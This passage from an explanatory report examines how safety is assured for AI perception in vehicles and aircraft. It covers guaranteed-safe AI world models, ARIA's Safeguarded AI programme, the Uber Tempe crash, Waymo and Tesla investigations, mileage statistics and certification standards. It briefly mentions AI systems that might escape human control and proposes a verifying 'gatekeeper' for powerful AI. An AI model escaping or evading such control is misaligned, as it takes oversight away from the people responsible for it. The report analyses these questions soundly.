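Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. A million miles of safe driving is weak evidence that a car will be safe next year if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. They rank world models from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is Level 1. A model that experts have fully audited is Level 3, and one that provably simplifies the laws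 of physics without leaving anything out is Level 4. The learned cameras in this section seem to belong at Level 1. Making the sun's altitude an explicit input helps, but the model's other calculations remain unreadable.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The obvious objection is that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, first, that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

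(1 − ε)ⁿ

The braking analysis has up to 238 steps, so a 99.9 per cent guarantee requires ε to be at most about one in 238,000. Confirming that by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, would take more than 700,000 independent trials without a failure. The formula is correct, but the hard part, measuring ε, still depends on the testing that the proposal was meant to improve on.

Their second reply concerns AI systems that might escape human control. Such a system could carry out complicated plans only if accurate predictions of the world were possible, so people should be able to build accurate models too. This argument has little bearing on perception, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can cause harm without any plan.

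Their best argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. In the New York subway proof, writing down the assumption about unpowered axles revealed that it was not quite true. But a trained image model stores its assumptions as thousands of weights, so a specialist cannot read through them and object to one.

Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a set of behaviours instead of predicting one. For a street, the set has to be large. A pedestrian one metre from the lane who starts running at 5 m/s can be in front of the car in 0.2 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop. A controller that must be safe for every behaviour in that set could pass pedestrians only at very low speed.

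### Can anyone specify what is safe?

Another objection is that many goals are hard to specify. Rules such as "stop before the obstacle" are routine in control engineering, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that broader goals are much harder to express. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what happens when people follow the advice. Forbidding advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

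They suggest using narrower substitutes where possible. Another option they give is a logical formula in which neural networks define human concepts. This is similar to the CLIP-based specifications described earlier and has the same weakness.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but says suitable world models are still challenging to construct. It also proposes rewriting what a network has learned as verified code. To illustrate the limits of this method, it gives the example of a physicist who could program an algorithm that steers a rocket, but not the image processing by which people recognise their mothers. This example suggests that the method suits controllers far better than perception networks.

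### The British programme in 2026

ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple launched on these ideas. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

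In November 2025 the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this kind of work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round will run to its end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects worth £22 million will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser.

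In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its leaders chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. Although difficulty with cameras was not a reason for the choice, it avoids the problem that limits the braking proofs, because a specification for software can refer directly to the program's data. Ammann still hopes to apply the tools to physical systems, but the main examples, balancing an energy grid and managing supply chains, do not depend on interpreting camera images.

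## Vehicles in service: what crash evidence and certification rules use in place of proof

Thousands of vehicles already use perception networks to drive themselves on public roads, and millions more use them to assist a human driver. Carmakers and taxi companies deployed these vehicles without waiting for proofs like those in the braking studies. The evidence for their safety comes from crash investigations, miles driven and rules about how engineers develop the software.

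### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The operator behind the wheel had a television show playing on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

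The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had computed. The car carried radar, eleven cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Radar supplied the first classification and lidar all the later ones:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
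| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a goal typical of its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

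Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her recorded positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary after each change. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane. Under either prediction the car would have passed her, so it did not brake. The NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

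### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around the object on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that requires braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe this happened 0.2 seconds before impact.

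A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was 22 m from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 m/s when the delay began. Stopping from that speed takes 27 m at 7 m/s², but only 21 m at the 9 m/s² that the police considered achievable on that road. Immediate braking at 9 m/s² might therefore just have prevented the collision, although real brakes need a moment to build up force. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

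The wrong predictions wasted more time than the delay did. Braking within both of Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction during the first three and a half seconds after the radar detected Herzberg would have let the car stop within those limits.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With the factory system on, the simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

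### Which property would have caught the fault

None of the proofs about images would have detected the failure, because local robustness covers small changes to a single input, and the lidar readings changed substantially as Herzberg walked and the car approached.

A closed-loop analysis probably would have caught it. Engineers could have calculated the weakest assumption on perception, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet, using a model in which perception always reports the right position but may attach any class to it. The analysis would have found collisions with a pedestrian whose class keeps changing, so the assumption would have been that an object keeps its class long enough for the system to measure its speed. Recordings from the test cars could have shown whether this was true.

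Keeping an object's recorded positions when its class changes removes the need for that assumption. This is a property of ordinary code and involves no pixels. But the analysis would have helped only if the model included someone crossing away from a crosswalk, a case the designers had overlooked.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence about how the software would perform in other crashes, since the engineers knew about this one when they made the changes.

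### Recalls of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its vehicles several times in 2025 and 2026. A manufacturer must describe the defect behind each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, so the descriptions are Waymo's own account.

One recall clearly involved perception. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, all 3,871 affected vehicles had new software meant to recognise such zones better and to slow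 the car when it detected a possible one.

The problem returned within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the company was still working on a remedy in late November. Retraining had not fully eliminated TaxiNet's errors at the runway crossing either.

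Other recalls involved cars whose perception worked. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Even a perfect proof about the car's perception network would not have prevented it from driving on.

### Restricting where the car may drive

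Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the operational design domain. On the same day, it used weather information and its maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The freeway ban likewise excludes a whole class of roads until someone can show that the cars handle closed lanes.

For a regulator, restrictions on road type and weather have a practical advantage over a bound on a network's error, because people can check them without relying on the perception network whose reliability is in doubt. A map shows whether a car is on a freeway, and a weather service can warn of heavy rain.

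The restriction works less well for conditions that only the car's own sensors can detect. Uber had limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced the route limit, but the operators were responsible for keeping to the weather limits. The car was within all of these limits on the night of the crash. None of them covered pedestrians away from crosswalks, and a map could not have shown where such a pedestrian would appear. Waymo can add planned roadworks to its maps, but not a lane that the police closed two minutes ago.

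### Cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has relied only on cameras since the company began to phase out radar in 2021. A separate program has to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the picture and warn the driver, who must be ready to take over.

In March 2026 the regulator moved its investigation of this program to a more advanced stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

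The investigation continues, and the agency has not yet found that the cars have a defect. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, writes that it could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. (The crash in Condon's title is a different one, in which the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.)

NHTSA's questions to Tesla resemble a request for a perception contract. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It also asks which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can answer that last question only for conditions it has thought of, and every detector of unfamiliar images has the same limitation.

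Investigators don't always trace a crash to perception, even when the car failed to react. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither car braked automatically before the impact, according to WardsAuto. But NTSB gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as a driver impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by a phone, who relied too much on the system. This finding fits a system that requires an attentive driver, but it gives little information about how often the software misses a stationary car. The board also called for stronger federal performance standards for these systems.

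### What miles without a death can establish

Crash reports describe failures but not how often they happen. To estimate that, one has to count miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is

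e^(−rn)

For r = 1.09/100,000,000, this falls to 5 per cent at n = 275 million. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no worse than the national one. After one death, it would need about 435 million miles to show the same.

A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be only 22 per cent. At a fifth of the human rate, the chance of having none would still be only 55 per cent.

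The test is also slightly unfair to a taxi fleet, because the national rate counts a death once even if two vehicles collided, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it.

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles. That is about one five-hundredth of the 275 million miles required. Waymo had recorded 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, and if its cars have since averaged 100 miles a day each, its total has passed 275 million.

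Companies can also compare less severe crashes, which are more frequent. If human drivers had a serious crash every five million miles, 15 million miles without one would support the same conclusion. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A difference that large over so many miles is hard to attribute to chance, but the figure comes from the company and depends on comparing its cars with people who drive on similar roads at similar times.

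A fleet's crash rate is also an average, like the coverage of a conformal prediction. A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do and still drive into closed lanes that nearly every human driver would avoid. California's regulator banned the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, although nobody had been hurt.

### What a software update does to the record

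The same system has to drive all 275 million miles, but driving software changes every few months. Waymo's school-bus recall followed one such change. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again too early. The software already had a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but the fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

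The corrected version followed on 5 November, 77 days later. Even if all 3,067 vehicles had driven 100 miles a day with the faulty version from the start, they would have covered about 24 million miles. At the human rate, that distance would result in 0.26 deaths on average, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 77 per cent chance of no deaths. Fatality figures can't distinguish a good release from a bad one in so short a time. Waymo found the fault when monitoring showed that its cars were passing school buses more often.

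Miles driven with earlier versions count as evidence only if an engineer can show that later changes made no difference to safety. A formal proof can be quicker to redo. If a company retrained one of the ACAS Xu networks, a verifier could recheck many of the old properties in seconds, whereas a fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 20 months to cover 275 million miles.

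Simulation is the usual substitute. Engineers can run the new software on recordings of old journeys, but once it brakes or steers differently from the recorded car, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. From then on, a simulator has to generate the images and the behaviour of other drivers, and the result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

Issuing a fix doesn't prove that a fault is gone either. Claims Journal reported that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

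### Why the car industry's older standard fits badly

US federal law does not require companies to get a regulator's approval before putting driving software on the road. Much of the safety discipline comes from industry standards, above all ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, with D the most demanding. They then write safety requirements, break them down into requirements for individual pieces of code, and test each piece against its requirements.

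The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A perception network that misses a pedestrian in fog has not malfunctioned in this sense, because the computer has carried out the network's arithmetic exactly as programmed. An engineer also cannot break down "detect pedestrians" into a requirement for each weight.

Measures of test coverage also become uninformative for perception networks. For level D, its strictest safety level, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests that exercise every condition in the code and show that each one affects the outcome. This helps with hand-written software because an untested branch may hide a fault. But a perception network's code has hardly any branches apart from its ReLUs, and a single photograph usually activates some of these and not others, so one test image could give nearly complete coverage.

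Formal verification of software is "recommended" at levels C and D, which is the weaker of two grades of recommendation, and has no recommendation at levels A and B. The European railway standard recommended it more strongly for the most critical software.

A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Developers following it search for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and try to reduce the number of unidentified dangerous situations. It describes perception failures much better than the standard it accompanies, but the evidence is mostly analysis and testing.

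ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It asks developers to:

- derive requirements for the AI component from the safety goals of the whole vehicle
- specify, check and maintain the data sets as carefully as the code
- analyse how the component's errors could lead to harm, and add protection elsewhere in the vehicle
- test the component and watch its performance after release
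- set out an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable

The ISO publicly available specification (PAS) doesn't require a formal proof or a network that people can understand, although developers may offer either as evidence. It also leaves developers to decide how many errors are acceptable. A PAS is provisional, and ISO must eventually turn it into another kind of standard or withdraw it.

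### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators apply stricter rules. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers of critical programs must trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to code and tests. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. A network's weights come from data, so developers can trace requirements to the training program but not to individual weights.

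The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute learning assurance. In its concept paper of 2024, the agency sets out a process with these main steps:

1. Define what the component must do and the operational design domain in which it must do it.
2. Collect data and show that they are correct and cover that domain.
3. Train the network and measure how well it performs on separate data.
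4. Convert it into the program that will run on the aircraft, and check that its required properties survive the conversion.
5. Test that program against the original requirements, and have someone check independently that the data and the training were adequate.

Step 4 deals with the gap between a verified network and the running program, which Jia and Rinard exploited. Step 2 is hardest for a camera, because someone has to list every condition that matters.

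EASA also asks for two forms of explainability. Developers and accident investigators need enough information to understand how the system behaved. Pilots or controllers need explanations they can use during operation, as far as their task requires them. Recording inputs and outputs with a measure of confidence can meet much of the first need, and EASA does not ask anyone to find circuits in the network.

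EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act without human supervision. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a proposal for detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal, with comments due by February 2026, does not bind manufacturers.

The industry's own standard has taken longer. Committees of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for aircraft, began work on it in 2019 under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324, and it was still a draft in 2025. It concentrates on networks whose training ends before they enter service, which avoids the question of whether a proof or test still holds if the weights change in flight.

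### The study with Collins Aerospace

EASA examined formal proof separately in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 study with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. The network in the study estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, using measurements of its condition over time.

Engineers can specify that a small measurement error should change such a network's estimate only slightly, and that the estimated life should not get longer when signs of wear increase and everything else stays the same. A verifier can check both properties over a stated range of inputs. The study treats such proofs as useful evidence for parts of learning assurance, especially the network's stability, and as an addition to testing.

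As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities. For a camera, the first property becomes local robustness, which has the limits described earlier. The second property has no obvious equivalent, because no single pixel value should make an aircraft appear further from the centre line.

### What a safety case contains

Several of these rules lead to a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around one. It lists many points that the argument must address but prescribes no particular test result.

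For the braking car, the main claim might be that it does not hit stationary obstacles on dry or wet city streets at up to 20 m/s. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car drives only on such streets and at such speeds | maps, speed limiter, weather service |
| If the distance error is at most 3 m, the car stops in time | formal proof |
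| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² | measurements on wet and dry roads |
| The distance error is at most 3 m | tests on labelled images |
| If the network fails, something else limits the harm | radar, run-time monitor |
| An update does not invalidate these claims | repeated tests, monitoring in service |

The fourth claim is the weakest. Even if the company tests 300,000 independent images from wet evenings and finds no error above 3 m, the true rate of such errors could still be one in 100,000 images, or about one per hour at 30 images per second. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the fifth claim, especially on whether the radar fails at the same times.

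A written safety case lets outsiders question its weak claims. Fortune reported that Uber's test unit in Tempe had no formal safety plan and no separate safety division. At that time, companies submitted safety assessments to the federal regulator voluntarily. The NTSB recommended making submission compulsory and having the regulator evaluate the assessments.

A safety case can become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.
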